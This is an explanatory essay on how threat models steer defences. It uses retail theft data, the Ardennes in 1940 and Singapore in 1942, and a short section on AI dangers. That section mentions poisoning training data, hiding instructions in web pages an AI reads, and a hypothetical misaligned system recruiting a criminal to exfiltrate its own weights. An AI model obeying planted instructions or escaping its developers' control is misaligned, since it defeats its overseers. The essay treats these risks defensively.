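# Misjudged threat models and the orientation of defences

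## What a threat model is and how it directs a defence

A threat model is a description of what someone wants to protect, who might attack it, what abilities the attacker has, and which routes the attack is expected to take. The term is common in computer security, but the practice is much older. A general who fortifies one frontier and leaves another open has a threat model, and so does a shopkeeper who buys a steel shutter, even if neither ever writes it down. Nobody can guard everything equally well, so defenders have to choose what to protect most, and they base that choice on who they expect to attack and how.

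### The parts of a threat model

Published definitions of a threat model differ in wording but agree on most of the content. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists critical assets, potential adversaries, vulnerabilities, attack vectors and mitigations. *ThreatGPT* (2025) includes assets, entry points and an "attacker model", meaning the adversary's characteristics, capabilities and likely behaviour. In *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Souppaya and Scarfone (2016) apply the method to "selected data within a system". That selection is part of the model, because whatever the modeller leaves out gets no further thought. This gives five parts, which the table applies to a shop whose owner fears burglars while a cashier is stealing from him.

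| Part | Question | The owner's model | The actual theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | What needs protection? | Stock and cash | The same stock and cash |
| Threat actor | From whom? | Burglars, strangers to the shop | A cashier with two years' service |
| Abilities | What can they do? | Force a lock, with ten minutes before the police come | Use a key, work the till, wait for months |
| Route (attack vector) | How do they reach the asset? | The front door, at night | The till, in opening hours |
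| Boundary | What counts as part of the problem? | The building and its entrances | Refunds, staff and deliveries as well |

A threat model needs to cover several kinds of ability. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University about AI models, divides an attacker's abilities into technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. A burglar may well have better tools and more accomplices than the cashier, but the cashier knows the stock and the dates of the stock count, and has all year to act. An owner who thinks of ability only as the strength to break a door will rate the cashier as harmless.

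Staff theft on the scale of this invented example also happens in real shops. The National Retail Federation, the US retail trade association, surveyed 177 retail brands for its *2023 Retail Security Survey* (2023). On average they had lost stock worth 1.6% of sales, and they attributed 36% of the loss to theft by outsiders, 29% to theft by employees and 27% to process failures and errors. A single theft by an employee also tends to be larger than one by a shoplifter. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, gives averages for 2018 of $1,361 per employee theft and $301.97 per shoplifting case.

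When the federation asked which risks had become more of a priority over the past year, 78.1% of respondents named organised retail crime and 48.5% named employee theft. The question was about change, so a retailer who already took staff theft seriously would have had no reason to name it, and the lower figure is not necessarily a mistake. Many retailers also fear organised thieves because of their violence. In that case the asset is staff safety, which requires a different threat model from the one for stock.

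### From the model to money, equipment and training

In a threat-modelling exercise on genomic data, NIST worked through four questions: what are we working on, what could go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? To answer the third, a team has to turn its beliefs about threats into specific defences and tasks. NIST's team ranked the threats and used the ranking to choose which to address first. When the budget is limited, a threat at the bottom of such a ranking may not be addressed at all.

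Retailers' spending also reflects the threats they have in mind. In the National Retail Federation survey, 31% of respondents had a team that worked only on organised retail crime, and 46% had put more internal resources into fighting it. The survey also found that 45% had increased their use of outside security staff, 48% had set aside more capital for equipment, and 53% had increased or were increasing training against workplace violence. The measures differ depending on who might steal. Against outsiders, retailers highly rated cameras, locking cases, off-duty police officers and devices that stop a loaded trolley at the exit. Against their own staff, they used software that flags unusual transactions, tip hotlines and alerts from the till. A tag alarm at the exit can detect a shoplifter but not a cashier who refunds a sale that never took place.

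A shop that planned for the wrong thief can still use some of what it bought. Cameras and transaction software appear on both of the federation's lists, and the shop can move a camera from the door to the till. Habits are harder to change, because guards trained to watch strangers catch strangers, those catches fill the incident log, and the shop bases next year's budget on that log.

A wrong figure can enter the process at the start. In April 2023 the National Retail Federation published a report that blamed organised retail crime for "nearly half" of $94.5 billion in inventory losses. It later retracted the claim, according to Axios' *NRF retraction of key retail theft claim fuels skeptics of issue's scale* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that an analyst at K2, the risk-management firm that worked on the report, had wrongly linked the federation's survey results to a separate figure of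 $45 billion from Senate testimony. The claim was implausible given the federation's own surveys, in which all theft by outsiders, organised or not, made up 36.5% of losses in the 26th edition and 36% in the 32nd. By the time of the retraction, people had been citing the wrong figure for months in the public debate about which threats shops should worry about.

### Fixed defences and mobile reserves

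How much harm a wrong threat model does depends on how easily the defender can move his defences. Suppose he has ten units of strength and two routes to cover, north and south, and six units are enough to stop an attack. If he sets all ten in concrete in the north, an attack from the south meets no resistance. If he fixes four in the north and keeps six on lorries between the two routes, he can still use all ten in the north, and the same wrong forecast only delays him by the time it takes to drive south. If the attacker needs two days to break through, a one-day drive gets the lorries there in time, but a three-day drive makes them no better than the concrete.

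A reserve therefore limits the harm from a misplaced defence to a delay, provided that someone notices the real attack in time and has not already sent the lorries elsewhere. But it usually gives less protection for the money than a prepared position, such as a shutter, which works every night without wages. A defender who is confident of the route has good reason to build a prepared position, though it leaves him less able to recover if he is wrong.

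Fixed defences take years to build, so they rest on a forecast made before construction began. They are also hard to hide, and an attacker who can see them can plan around them. Security researchers use the term displacement for an attacker's move from a defended target or route to a less defended one. The classic examples are the Maginot Line, which the German army outflanked in 1940, and the coastal guns of Singapore, which Britain had installed against ships.

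Some decisions about AI cannot be undone. Zhang concentrates on open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters that make the model work, so that anyone can download, copy and alter them. A developer who keeps the weights private can still watch how people use the model, update its filters, cut off a customer or shut the service down. Publishing the weights removes all of these options, so a developer who was wrong about who would misuse the model, or how, can no longer use them to correct the mistake.

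### Four errors, and a shortage

Threat models go wrong in four main ways, and each needs a different repair.

The owner in the table has the wrong actor in his threat model, so a stronger or second shutter will not help him. He needs a list of everyone who can reach the stock, including the people he pays.

A defender can also identify the right actor but expect the wrong route of attack. The retail trade's 2026 figures, reported in SecurityInfoWatch's *NRF Study*, show that shoplifting fell in 2025 while phone scams, gift card fraud and loyalty fraud rose, as organised retail crime spread beyond the shop floor. A retailer who had correctly identified organised crime as the threat but spent everything on locking cases would have left those other routes undefended. *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Ross Anderson's survey of security failures in retail banking, found that designers had prepared for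 cryptanalysis (attacks on the cipher itself), while most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures. Anderson concluded that the designers' threat model "was wrong". Schneier's *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* explains that attackers rarely break cryptography through its mathematics because other parts of the system are much easier to break.

Sometimes the planner thinks of an attack but wrongly dismisses it as infeasible. Suppose the shop owner considers his cashier and decides that she cannot steal through the till because he checks the cash against the sales record every evening. She can still pass goods to a friend without scanning them. No sale is recorded, so the drawer balances even though the stock is gone. The trade calls this sweethearting, and the National Retail Federation survey lists it among the four most common methods of staff theft. An outsider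 will find this kind of error hard to spot because the plan includes the attack and gives a plausible reason for ignoring it.

The last error is in where the boundary is drawn. In the same survey, 57% of respondents left supply-chain losses out of their count of missing stock, and 78% left out losses of goods sold online. Thefts from lorries and warehouses may therefore be missing from the figure used to set the security budget. A threat model that includes only thieves also omits the 27% of losses that came from process failures and mistakes.

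All four differ from having a correct model but too small a budget. An owner may know that the cashier is stealing but be unable to afford the software that would catch her. One rough test is to imagine the same defence at twice the size. A second shutter would not stop the cashier stealing, so an owner who relied on shutters had the wrong model. If twice as many till checks would have caught her, the problem was the budget. The test is not always clear, because a planner who underrates a threat will also underfund the defence against it. Nor does a loss prove that either the model or the budget was wrong. If an owner puts the chance of a break-in through the roof at one in twenty and spends accordingly, a single break-in does not show that the estimate was mistaken.

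### Red teams and capability evaluations

One way to look for such errors is to pay someone to attack the system. The practice comes from military war games, in which some officers play the enemy and try to defeat their own side's plan. American planners in the Cold War used red for the side that played the Soviet Union and blue for their own, which is where the term "red team" comes from. Computer security adopted the practice and the term, and AI developers borrowed both from computer security.

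Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, treat the imitation of a real adversary as the defining feature of red teaming. They want the red team to write down an explicit threat model, with a particular attacker's goals, resources and methods, because there are far too many possible attacks to try them all. Before a test begins, the red team and the host organisation also agree on its scope. If the host asks for a test of only one part of its defences, the report will cover only that part. The red team can therefore inherit the host's assumption about where an attack would come from, when that assumption should itself be tested. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), red teaming works well in practice for finding vulnerabilities, but red teams sometimes miss them.

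A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone has used it that way. Evaluators may give the system a fixed series of tasks, or they may measure its uplift, which is how much it adds to what people could already do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study as a comparison between people who have the AI system and a baseline, such as people who have only the internet.

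*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), uses capability evaluations to find out whether a model needs safeguards, and red teaming to find out whether those safeguards are good enough. If a model scores low on tasks that represent the dangerous uses, Shah and colleagues would argue that serious misuse is implausible and that no safeguards are necessary. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor quoted by Zhang, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Krueger's argument is stronger where the choice of tasks is in doubt, because a low score is good evidence about the tasks in the test, but is evidence about real attacks only to the extent that the testers chose the tasks an attacker would need.

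### Three kinds of AI danger

The word "threat" covers three different situations when the subject is AI, and the threat actor changes from one to the next.

In an attack on an AI system, the system is the asset. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, sorts attacks into eleven types by technical method and links each type to what it can damage: confidentiality, integrity or availability. For instance, an attacker may plant bad examples in the training data or hide instructions in a web page that the system will read and follow.

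In harmful use, the system may be working perfectly. The user is the adversary, and the people who need protection are outside the interaction. Shah and colleagues call this misuse and give the example of a hacker who gets an AI system's help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

An AI system can cause harm without a hostile human. Shah and colleagues call it misalignment when the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when it does not know that harm will follow. For example, a system that runs a power grid might overload a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. They address mistakes with ordinary safety engineering, such as testing. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the AI system as an untrusted insider. Like the cashier, it already has the keys, so a lock on the front door does not stop it.

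A defence against one of these dangers may be useless against another. Tight security around a model's weights will not stop a paying customer from asking for malware, and vetting customers will not stop an agent from overloading a power line. A single case can also involve more than one of these dangers. A user who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards is attacking the system to misuse it, and Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights. In such cases they would mainly combine the defences from each area, and they leave measures designed for the combination to future work.

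## France and the Ardennes in 1940: a route judged too slow to matter

The fall of France is the most familiar case of a defence that faced the wrong way. During the 1930s France fortified its border with Germany. The German army began its six-week campaign on 10 May 1940 by attacking further north, through the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. It sent most of its tanks through the Ardennes, a hilly, forested region in southern Belgium and Luxembourg. The leading tank corps crossed the river Meuse at Sedan, just inside France. On 20 May German tanks reached the English Channel and cut off the best French and British divisions, which had advanced into Belgium.

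Two French decisions did more to cause the defeat than building the Maginot Line, whose name has since become shorthand for expensive false security. French planners judged that an attack through the Ardennes would be slow, and they sent the reserve that could have met it to the opposite end of the front.

### What the Maginot Line was for

France built the Maginot Line, named after André Maginot, a minister of war, between 1929 and 1938. Its strongest part, a deep belt of underground forts, gun turrets and tank obstacles, faced Germany and ended at La Ferté, 20 kilometres east of Sedan.

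One purpose of the Maginot Line was to make up for France's shortage of soldiers. France had 39 million people to Germany's 70 million. *The Twenty Years Armistice and the “Mechanical Force”*, a student paper by Ng on French defence policy, puts the number of recruits for 1936 to 1940 at almost half of what it should have been, because of deaths in the First World War and the fall in births that followed. France had also shortened military service, to eighteen months in 1923 and to one year in 1928. *Contingency Plans for War in Western Europe, 1920-1940*, a RAND Corporation study by Jacobsen, Levine and Schwabe (1985), traces the decision to build the line to that one-year term, which shrank the standing army just as French troops were about to leave the Rhineland.

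The forts were also meant to protect mobilisation. French generals feared that Germany would strike with its standing army before France could call up its reservists, which took two to three weeks. Garrisons in concrete forts could hold the border for that long.

The planners of the Maginot Line expected Germany to attack through Belgium and even hoped it would. An attack that avoided the forts would have to come through Belgium or Switzerland, and in Belgium the French could fight it away from their own industrial north. The weak point was the junction between the fixed forts and the field armies that would march north, on the Meuse around Sedan.

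### The Dyle plan and the missing reserve

General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, drew up three versions of the advance into Belgium, and each new version sent his troops further from France. Shuster (2023) compares them in *Trying Not to Lose It*. Under the Escaut plan of September 1939, the French and British would stop at the river Escaut in western Belgium, and much of the Seventh Army would wait in reserve near Reims. In November Gamelin drafted the Dyle plan, which moved the line 65 to 95 kilometres further east, to the river Dyle between Antwerp and Namur, and put the whole Seventh Army at its northern end. In March 1940 he added the Breda variant, which sent the Seventh Army another 48 kilometres, into the Netherlands, to link up with the Dutch.

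Gamelin had committed his mobile reserve, the Seventh Army, before the attack began. It included some of the most mobile French troops. Reims is about 100 kilometres by road from Sedan, but in its new position the army would be some 240 kilometres from where the Germans broke through. It would also be in contact with the enemy, so it would have to break off one battle before it could join another.

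Gamelin wanted to advance into the Low Countries mainly because he was short of men. He believed that France could not hold Germany alone, and the advance would bring him 22 Belgian and 10 Dutch divisions and help to keep Britain in the war. In numbers he succeeded, since in May 151 Allied divisions faced 135 German ones. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that available resources shaped the war plans of the 1930s far more than threat assessment did. If they are right, Gamelin's forecast of a German attack across the Belgian plain was partly a convenient military reason for an advance he already wanted to make.

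General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the front against Germany, objected to the Breda variant. He pointed out that it took away his reserve and that the Germans might make their main effort against the French centre. Gamelin replied that abandoning the Netherlands was out of the question.

### An estimate in days

The French estimated how long the Germans would take to cross the Ardennes, which implies that they thought a crossing was possible. In the popular account, their generals believed that tanks could not get through at all, and some of their remarks do sound like that. Gamelin called the region "Europe's best tank obstacle", and Marshal Philippe Pétain, the hero of the First World War battle of Verdun, called it impenetrable. But the publisher Pen & Sword, describing a book by Paul Dawson, quotes Pétain with a condition attached: "The Ardennes are impassable for tanks provided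 enough anti-tank measures are taken." A publisher's description is thin evidence, but the condition fits the way the French planned.

French planners estimated that a German force would need five to nine days to get through the Ardennes forest and two weeks to reach the Meuse. General André-Gaston Prételat, who tested the route in an exercise in 1938, estimated a much shorter time.

| | Time to reach the Meuse | Time to cross it |
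|---|---|---|
| French planners' estimate | Two weeks (24 May) | Later still |
| Prételat's estimate, 1938 | At most 60 hours (12 May) | One more day (13 May) |
| German army, May 1940 | 57 hours (12 May) | One more day (13 May) |

The dates are counted from the start of the attack at dawn on 10 May. On the planners' timetable, the Germans would have reached the Meuse four days after the day they actually reached the sea.

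The estimate mattered because the whole case for a thin defence at Sedan rested on it. Let T be the time the Germans needed to reach and cross the river, R the time the French needed to recognise that the main attack was coming that way, and M the time they needed to move enough troops to stop it. A thin defence is then good enough if

T > R + M.

Suppose French reinforcements needed ten days to reach Sedan after the German advance began. If the Germans took two weeks to get through the Ardennes and attack across the Meuse, the reinforcements would arrive four days before the attack. If the Germans took three and a half days, as they did in 1940, the reinforcements would arrive six and a half days late. A planner could therefore reasonably choose to defend Sedan lightly if he accepted the two-week estimate, but not if he accepted Prételat's shorter one.

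The error also made the river quicker to cross, because the generals, expecting to have time to reinforce it, gave it poor troops and unfinished defences.

### The troops and defences at Sedan

Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*, by the German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, reports that the French put one division in the sector, the 55th Infantry, a category B division. Most of its men were reservists over thirty who had done their active service long before. In the battle as a whole, about 20,000 French soldiers with 174 artillery pieces faced some 60,000 Germans with 141 artillery pieces, more than 750 tanks and the support of nearly 1,500 aircraft. The German corps commander, General Heinz Guderian, used the aircraft in place of heavy guns, which he had no time to bring up.

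The French Second Army had 16,000 mines for a front of about 70 kilometres. It set aside 14,000 for cavalry in the Ardennes and for blockhouses on the border, which left 2,000 for the Meuse. Its 55th Division received 422, and almost none of those had been laid when the tanks came. The sector had 103 bunkers by 10 May, but many lacked shutters for their gun ports, and some had no door. At the northern tip of the river's bend, where the Germans made their main crossing, a stretch of 1.5 kilometres had no bunkers.

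On this part of the front, the generals worked hard to defend the Stenay gap, the stretch between La Ferté and Sedan, because it had no major natural obstacle. Sedan looked safer because it had a river and steep heights behind it. On 7 May General Charles Huntziger, who commanded the Second Army, said he did not believe the Germans "will ever consider attacking in the region of Sedan".

Frieser argues that the decisive French mistake was building too many bunkers. Construction work left the men of the 55th Division little time to train. When a lieutenant ordered firing practice with an anti-tank gun in a quarry, his superiors gave him fifteen days' arrest. The army also kept taking companies out of the line for building, farm work or training and returning them to different positions, so many soldiers did not know the ground or the units beside them. Doubling the concrete would have made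 these problems worse, since the same men would have had to pour it.

### What the French command did with the evidence

Prételat's exercise was the most precise of the warnings. It simulated a German attack through the Ardennes by two tank brigades and seven divisions, four of them motorised infantry. The French side lost so badly that officers questioned whether to publish the result, fearing it would damage morale. A single exercise does not settle a question, because its result depends on the rules and the players' skill. But this one differed by a factor of more than five from the figure on which the defence of the Meuse depended, and the planners did not revise that figure.

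Pierre Taittinger, a member of parliament who sat on its army committee, toured the Ardennes front in March 1940. On 21 March he sent a report to Gamelin and Édouard Daladier, the war minister. He called the defences at Sedan "rudimentary, not to say embryonic" and thought that the army relied too much on the woods and the river. Huntziger mocked Taittinger's military competence in his reply and wrote that the sector needed no urgent measures. But three weeks later he asked for four more divisions to work on the defences, and his superiors refused.

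Frieser overstates the case when he calls Taittinger the only Frenchman who guessed the real point of attack. Prételat had tried out the same route two years earlier, and Georges had raised the possibility of an attack on the centre. Taittinger had seen a weak place, remembered that Prussia and its allies had won their great victory of 1870 there, and feared what would happen if the Germans attacked there again. He did not claim to know what they intended, and his argument needed no secret information about them. Huntziger could have checked it by counting doors and gun shutters.

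Intelligence on German movements was harder to use. Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail*, an unsigned account of the battle, lists a report of 13 March 1940 that the Germans were assembling bridging equipment opposite Luxembourg, and another two days later that they were moving more and more tanks opposite Luxembourg and southern Belgium. Even more French intelligence pointed to an attack through Switzerland, which never came. Gamelin had split his headquarters in January, and no senior officer had the job of putting the reports together and comparing them with the plan. The American historian Ernest May argues similarly in *Strange Victory*, which Shuster cites, that the French had many clues about the Ardennes but nobody combined them into an estimate of German intentions.

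Jacobsen and colleagues add two reasons why the clues made so little impression. Several times during the winter, Germany seemed about to attack, and each false alarm made the next report easier to discount. The French command also had excellent information from Hitler's opponents inside the German army, which made it confident that it could see through German plans.

### The Germans change their plan

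For several months Gamelin's forecast was correct. General Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, drew up the first German plans in autumn 1939 and put the main effort in central Belgium. General Erich von Manstein, chief of staff of an army group further south, thought such an attack could not win a decisive victory. From October he argued for a main thrust through the Ardennes to Sedan, which would come in behind the Allied armies as they advanced into Belgium. Guderian persuaded him that the tanks should then drive straight on to the Channel.

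On 10 January 1940 a German aircraft carrying parts of the invasion plan crashed in Belgium, and the papers fell into Belgian hands. The Mechelen incident, as it is known, led to a new review and probably helped along a change of plan that was already under way. Manstein had been pressing his case for three months by then, Hitler already disliked Halder's plan as too predictable, and the army staff had tested a thrust through the Ardennes in a war game at the end of December. Some accounts nevertheless treat the crash as the reason Germany changed its plan.

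Halder found Manstein troublesome and had him promoted to a command in eastern Germany. Manstein's former staff then reached Hitler through one of his aides, and on 17 February Manstein explained the idea to Hitler in person. Halder issued the new plan, which moved the main German attack to the south, on 24 February. Seventeen days later, on 12 March, Gamelin sent Georges his instruction for the Breda variant, committing his reserve to the north. The report about bridging equipment opposite Luxembourg came the next day.

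The Germans tested their forecast of what the French would do. Vego (2012) describes a game that the army staff played over several days between Christmas and the new year at Zossen, near Berlin. Colonel Ulrich Liss, who headed the intelligence department for the western armies, commanded the Allied side and was told to decide as an enemy commander would. The game convinced the staff that a thrust through the Ardennes would be highly effective. In *Strange Victory*, May gives Liss great credit for correctly judging how the Allies would react, according to StrategyPage's review of the book. The reviewer attributes this to Liss's expertise on the subject, which is in tension with May's advice that policymakers should discount the views of area experts.

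The German staff also treated the Ardennes as a problem of time, but it calculated that time vehicle by vehicle. In another exercise that Vego describes, officers took German and Belgian maps and aerial photographs, marked the capacity of every road and parking place, and plotted where each column would be at any hour. They based the columns' speed on how fast tanks had moved in peacetime and in Poland. In April General Georg-Hans Reinhardt, who commanded another tank corps, rehearsed his own part and found serious flaws in the traffic plan. He objected without success, and four days before the attack he learned that he would have only two roads.

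When aerial photographs seemed to show a row of powerful bunkers on the far bank of the Meuse, above Sedan, several German generals wanted to attack elsewhere. A specialist, Major Stiotta, examined the pictures and found that they showed building sites with half-finished bunkers. Meanwhile the infantry practised with rubber boats on the Moselle until, as one of their commanders recalled, every man could handle a boat like an engineer.

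### Whether the Maginot Line failed

The line served its three purposes fairly well. The Germans made their main attack through Belgium and Luxembourg, as its builders had wanted. France mobilised undisturbed in September 1939, partly because of the forts and partly because most of the German army was in Poland. The line also cost less than its reputation suggests. Ng puts the price at about 5.3 billion francs, compared with 14 billion for the 1936 arms programme and 65 billion for the 1939 programme. France was not short of tanks in 1940, though it could have bought more if it had not built the forts. Counts of the tanks on the western front range from near equality to a French lead of about 750.

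It is less clear that the line saved manpower. Ng points out that it tied down a substantial part of the army and denies that it was a workable way to save troops. Once the fighting started, Georges was reluctant to take troops from behind it, possibly because he still feared an attack through Switzerland. When the Germans attacked the fort at La Ferté as a diversion, the French command sent heavy tanks there from Sedan, while the German breakthrough was developing about ten miles to the north.

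Not every historian defends the Maginot Line. A review in The Spectator Australia (2025) presents Kevin Passmore's *The Maginot Line* as an explanation of why the line "proved such a failure". But the Germans still had to cross the Meuse beyond the end of the forts, and French planners had known for years where that was. They had relied on the river, the forest and a reserve to protect the area, but by May the reserve was on its way to Breda.

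### Other explanations of the defeat

Shuster blames the planning, arguing that Gamelin prepared for only one German course of action, the one he would have chosen himself, and that the campaign was nearly lost before it began. Other historians think the French could have survived a wrong forecast if they had reacted faster.

The argument that the French reacted too slowly starts with their doctrine, which Robert Doughty traces in *The Seeds of Disaster*. Between the wars the army taught "methodical battle", in which senior officers controlled the fighting from command posts in the rear and troops advanced in short, prepared steps behind artillery. This suited a conscript army that could not sustain heavy losses, but it took time. The unsigned account from Weapons and Warfare gives the example of Houx, further down the Meuse, where German soldiers under General Erwin Rommel first crossed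 before midnight on 12 May. The French corps commander heard nothing until seven the next morning, and the army commander did not understand how serious the crossing was until that evening. At Sedan the French launched their counterattacks late on both 14 and 15 May. Even after Georges knew that the main attack had come through the Ardennes, he expected the Germans to turn south-east, behind the Maginot Line, and he placed few troops in their path to the west. Colonel A. Goutard, in a passage in American Heritage's *excess caution*, similarly blamed a high command whose ideas dated from 1918.

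These explanations are more compatible than they seem, because they concern different parts of the same inequality. Shuster criticises Gamelin for misjudging T and then lengthening M by sending the Seventh Army away. The critics of doctrine describe a large R and a large M. The slow command would have mattered less, and methodical battle would have been adequate, if the Germans had really needed two weeks. According to the Weapons and Warfare account, the French commander Joseph Joffre made an equally bad mistake about the German attack in 1914 but had time to correct it.

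Chance could also have changed the result. The economic historian Adam Tooze calls the German plan a risky improvisation. The tanks and lorries in the Ardennes stood in long columns on a few roads, and bombing could have thrown the advance into chaos. But from 10 May the Allies sent their bombers to northern Belgium, where they expected the main battle. Guderian and other tank commanders then raced for the Channel against orders, faster than Halder's plan allowed. Neither the French nor the Germans could have predicted all of this in March.

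Gamelin could not imagine that the Germans would stake most of their tanks on a few forest roads. The element of luck in the German plan makes this easier to understand, but it does not excuse the lack of a reserve. Most German generals also thought the plan much too risky, and many of its supporters backed it because they saw no other way to win.

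## Singapore in 1942: the right forecast and the wrong equipment

Singapore, then a British colony, is an island at the southern tip of the Malay Peninsula. Between the wars Britain built its main naval base in the Far East on the island's north shore. Japanese troops landed in northern Malaya and southern Thailand on 8 December 1941 and fought their way south. On the night of 8 February 1942 they crossed the narrow strait from the mainland state of Johore to the island, and a week later Lieutenant-General Arthur Percival, the British commander in Malaya, surrendered. Unlike the French planners, who had thought the route through the Ardennes too slow to matter, British officers in Malaya had predicted the attackers' route four years in advance, but much of the island's equipment was still meant for a different attack.

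### The guns that supposedly faced the wrong way

The best-known story about the defeat is that Singapore's large coastal guns pointed out to sea and could not turn to meet an enemy coming overland. The story predates the surrender. On 23 January, Bowden (1942), Australia's representative in Singapore, told his government in *Cablegram 69* that all the island's fixed defences were "directed seawards". His informant was Major-General Frank Keith Simmons, who commanded the fortress.

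But the day before, Percival's headquarters had told General Archibald Wavell, the Allied supreme commander in the region, that the Johore Battery could fire on Johore Bahru, the town at the mainland end of the causeway. Fort Siloso's *Johore 15 Inch BL Battery*, part of a website on Singapore's coastal forts, reprints the signals. The battery, at Changi in the east, had three of the island's five 15-inch guns, its heaviest. The other two formed the Buona Vista Battery in the south-west. Four days after the first signal, headquarters gave the Johore Battery's arcs of fire gun by gun. Gun No. 1 could reach only the part of the mainland to the east. Guns 2 and 3 could also fire west-north-west, towards Johore Bahru, over arcs of 7 and 23 degrees.

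Gun No. 1 stood on a mounting that British engineers had designed for Singapore. The other four guns stood on a model first built for Spain, which let them turn through a wider arc and fire twice as fast, according to Fort Siloso's *15 Inch Gun*. Naval Historical Review's *The Guns of Singapore* (1976) reports that both 15-inch batteries fired on Japanese troops, but other accounts hold that the guns at Buona Vista could not turn far enough and never fired.

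From 5 to 12 February, the Johore Battery shelled Johore Bahru and the causeway and joined in the battles for Bukit Timah and Pasir Panjang, on Singapore island, according to Roots' *Johore Battery*, a Singapore heritage page. It fired about 194 shells, all armour-piercing. The coast batteries together fired more than 2,000 shells of all sizes.

An armour-piercing shell has a thick steel body and a fairly small explosive charge, which goes off after the shell has broken through a ship's side. Among infantry, it tends to bury itself in soft ground before it explodes, and the earth absorbs much of the blast. A high-explosive shell bursts at the surface and throws fragments over a wide area. In late January headquarters had one high-explosive shell for its 15-inch guns, obtained from the naval base, and 25 to 30 for each of its smaller 9.2-inch guns. It asked for 250 for the 15-inch guns and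 450 for the 9.2-inch guns, but none arrived before the surrender. The gunners would also have struggled to see where their shells fell, because the ground gave poor views and Japanese fighters controlled the air.

Royal Museums Greenwich's *The Fatal Fortress*, a catalogue summary of a history by Bill Clements, attributes the defeat to failures of command and a lack of suitable ammunition, not to the position of the guns. The claim that the defences faced the wrong way fits the infantry positions much better. FEPOW Family's *The Singapore Fortress*, on a website for the families of Far East prisoners of war, reproduces part of the official despatch in which Percival described those positions. The army had built concrete pillboxes about 600 yards apart along 20 miles of the south coast and added mines, barbed wire and searchlights. When the war with Japan began, it had built no defences on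 the northern and western shores.

### A base to hold until the fleet arrived

Britain decided to build the naval base in 1921 but kept its main fleet in European waters. If war broke out with Japan, the fleet would sail east, and the garrison had to protect the base until it arrived. Percival explained in his despatch (The London Gazette, 1948) that planners expected the fleet to control the sea from then on, so Japan's only chance would be a *coup de main*, a sudden attack from the sea on the island itself. The long voyage from Japan would limit the size of the attacking force and make surprise unlikely. Aircraft had a short range, and planners thought the enemy could use them against Singapore only from a strip of the Malayan coast near Mersing, in eastern Johore. Heavy guns and a small garrison were a sensible defence against such an attack.

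In 1937 official policy still allowed at most 70 days for the fleet to arrive. The figure settled how long the garrison had to hold out, and it also settled which attacks the planners had to consider. If P is the time until relief and A is the time an attack needs, the garrison has to worry only about attacks for which

A < P.

While planners expected the fleet to reach Singapore within 70 days, they could discount a slow campaign from a distant landing place, because the fleet would arrive before the enemy finished.

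In the summer of 1939 the government accepted that a war in Europe might delay the fleet, and it raised the "Period before Relief", the time Singapore would have to hold out until the fleet arrived, to 180 days. In August 1940, after the fall of France, the Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the three armed services) recognised that Britain could not send the fleet. From then on, the length of a Japanese campaign was no longer a reason to dismiss it. Britain did eventually send a battleship and a battlecruiser, *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*, but Japanese aircraft sank both off the Malayan coast on 10 December 1941.

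McCrum points out in *Singapore, February 1942* that Singapore surrendered just 70 days after the first Japanese landings. Percival's army therefore held out against the overland attack for about as long as the planners of 1937 had allowed for the fleet's voyage, but it had far more troops than they had envisaged, and no fleet was on its way.

### The forecast of 1937

Major-General William Dobbie commanded in Malaya from 1935 to 1939, and Percival was his senior staff officer. In November 1937 Dobbie had him write an appreciation, or military assessment, of how the Japanese would attack Singapore. Percival wrote it from the Japanese side. He reasoned that the situation in Europe made it unlikely that the British fleet could arrive within 70 days, which would give the Japanese time for a more deliberate attack. In his plan, they would seize the airfields in southern Thailand and in Kelantan,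 in north-east Malaya, along with the island of Penang and the ports and airfields of Borneo, before starting the main operation against Singapore.

Percival concluded that Malaya needed more aircraft, small naval craft and infantry, larger food stocks, and stronger defences in the north and in Johore. Dobbie sent the paper to the War Office. In May 1938 he added an assessment, quoted in The London Gazette, that called an attack from the north "the greatest potential danger to the fortress". He answered the usual objection by writing that "the jungle is not in most places impassable for infantry".

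The forecast was very good, and wrong only in one detail, the season. On 8 December 1941 the Japanese landed at Kota Bharu in Kelantan and at Singora and Patani in southern Thailand. The army had established in 1937 that troops could land on the east coast during the north-east monsoon, but it thought the enemy would avoid December to February if possible.

Percival published this account after losing the campaign, so he had an interest in showing that he had foreseen it. In a January 1937 lecture, he described the task as protecting the base until the fleet arrived, and did not mention southern Thailand or northern Malaya. But he may have changed his mind in the ten months between the lecture and the appreciation, and Dobbie's words of 1938 support his account. *A History Lesson the First Batch Did Not Get*, from Singapore's defence ministry, describes an attack down the peninsula as "an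 article of faith" for every commander from Dobbie onwards.

### Why so little changed

Dobbie wanted a line of defences across southern Johore, far enough forward to keep Japanese artillery out of range of the naval base. The War Office cut his estimate so heavily that the army never finished the line. Percival used Dobbie's reasoning to explain why the island's north shore had no defences. The base stood on that shore, so an enemy who had reached the strait could already shell it, and the garrison would have failed in its task. It therefore made sense to spend money further forward, but the army had only an unfinished line there and nothing prepared behind it.

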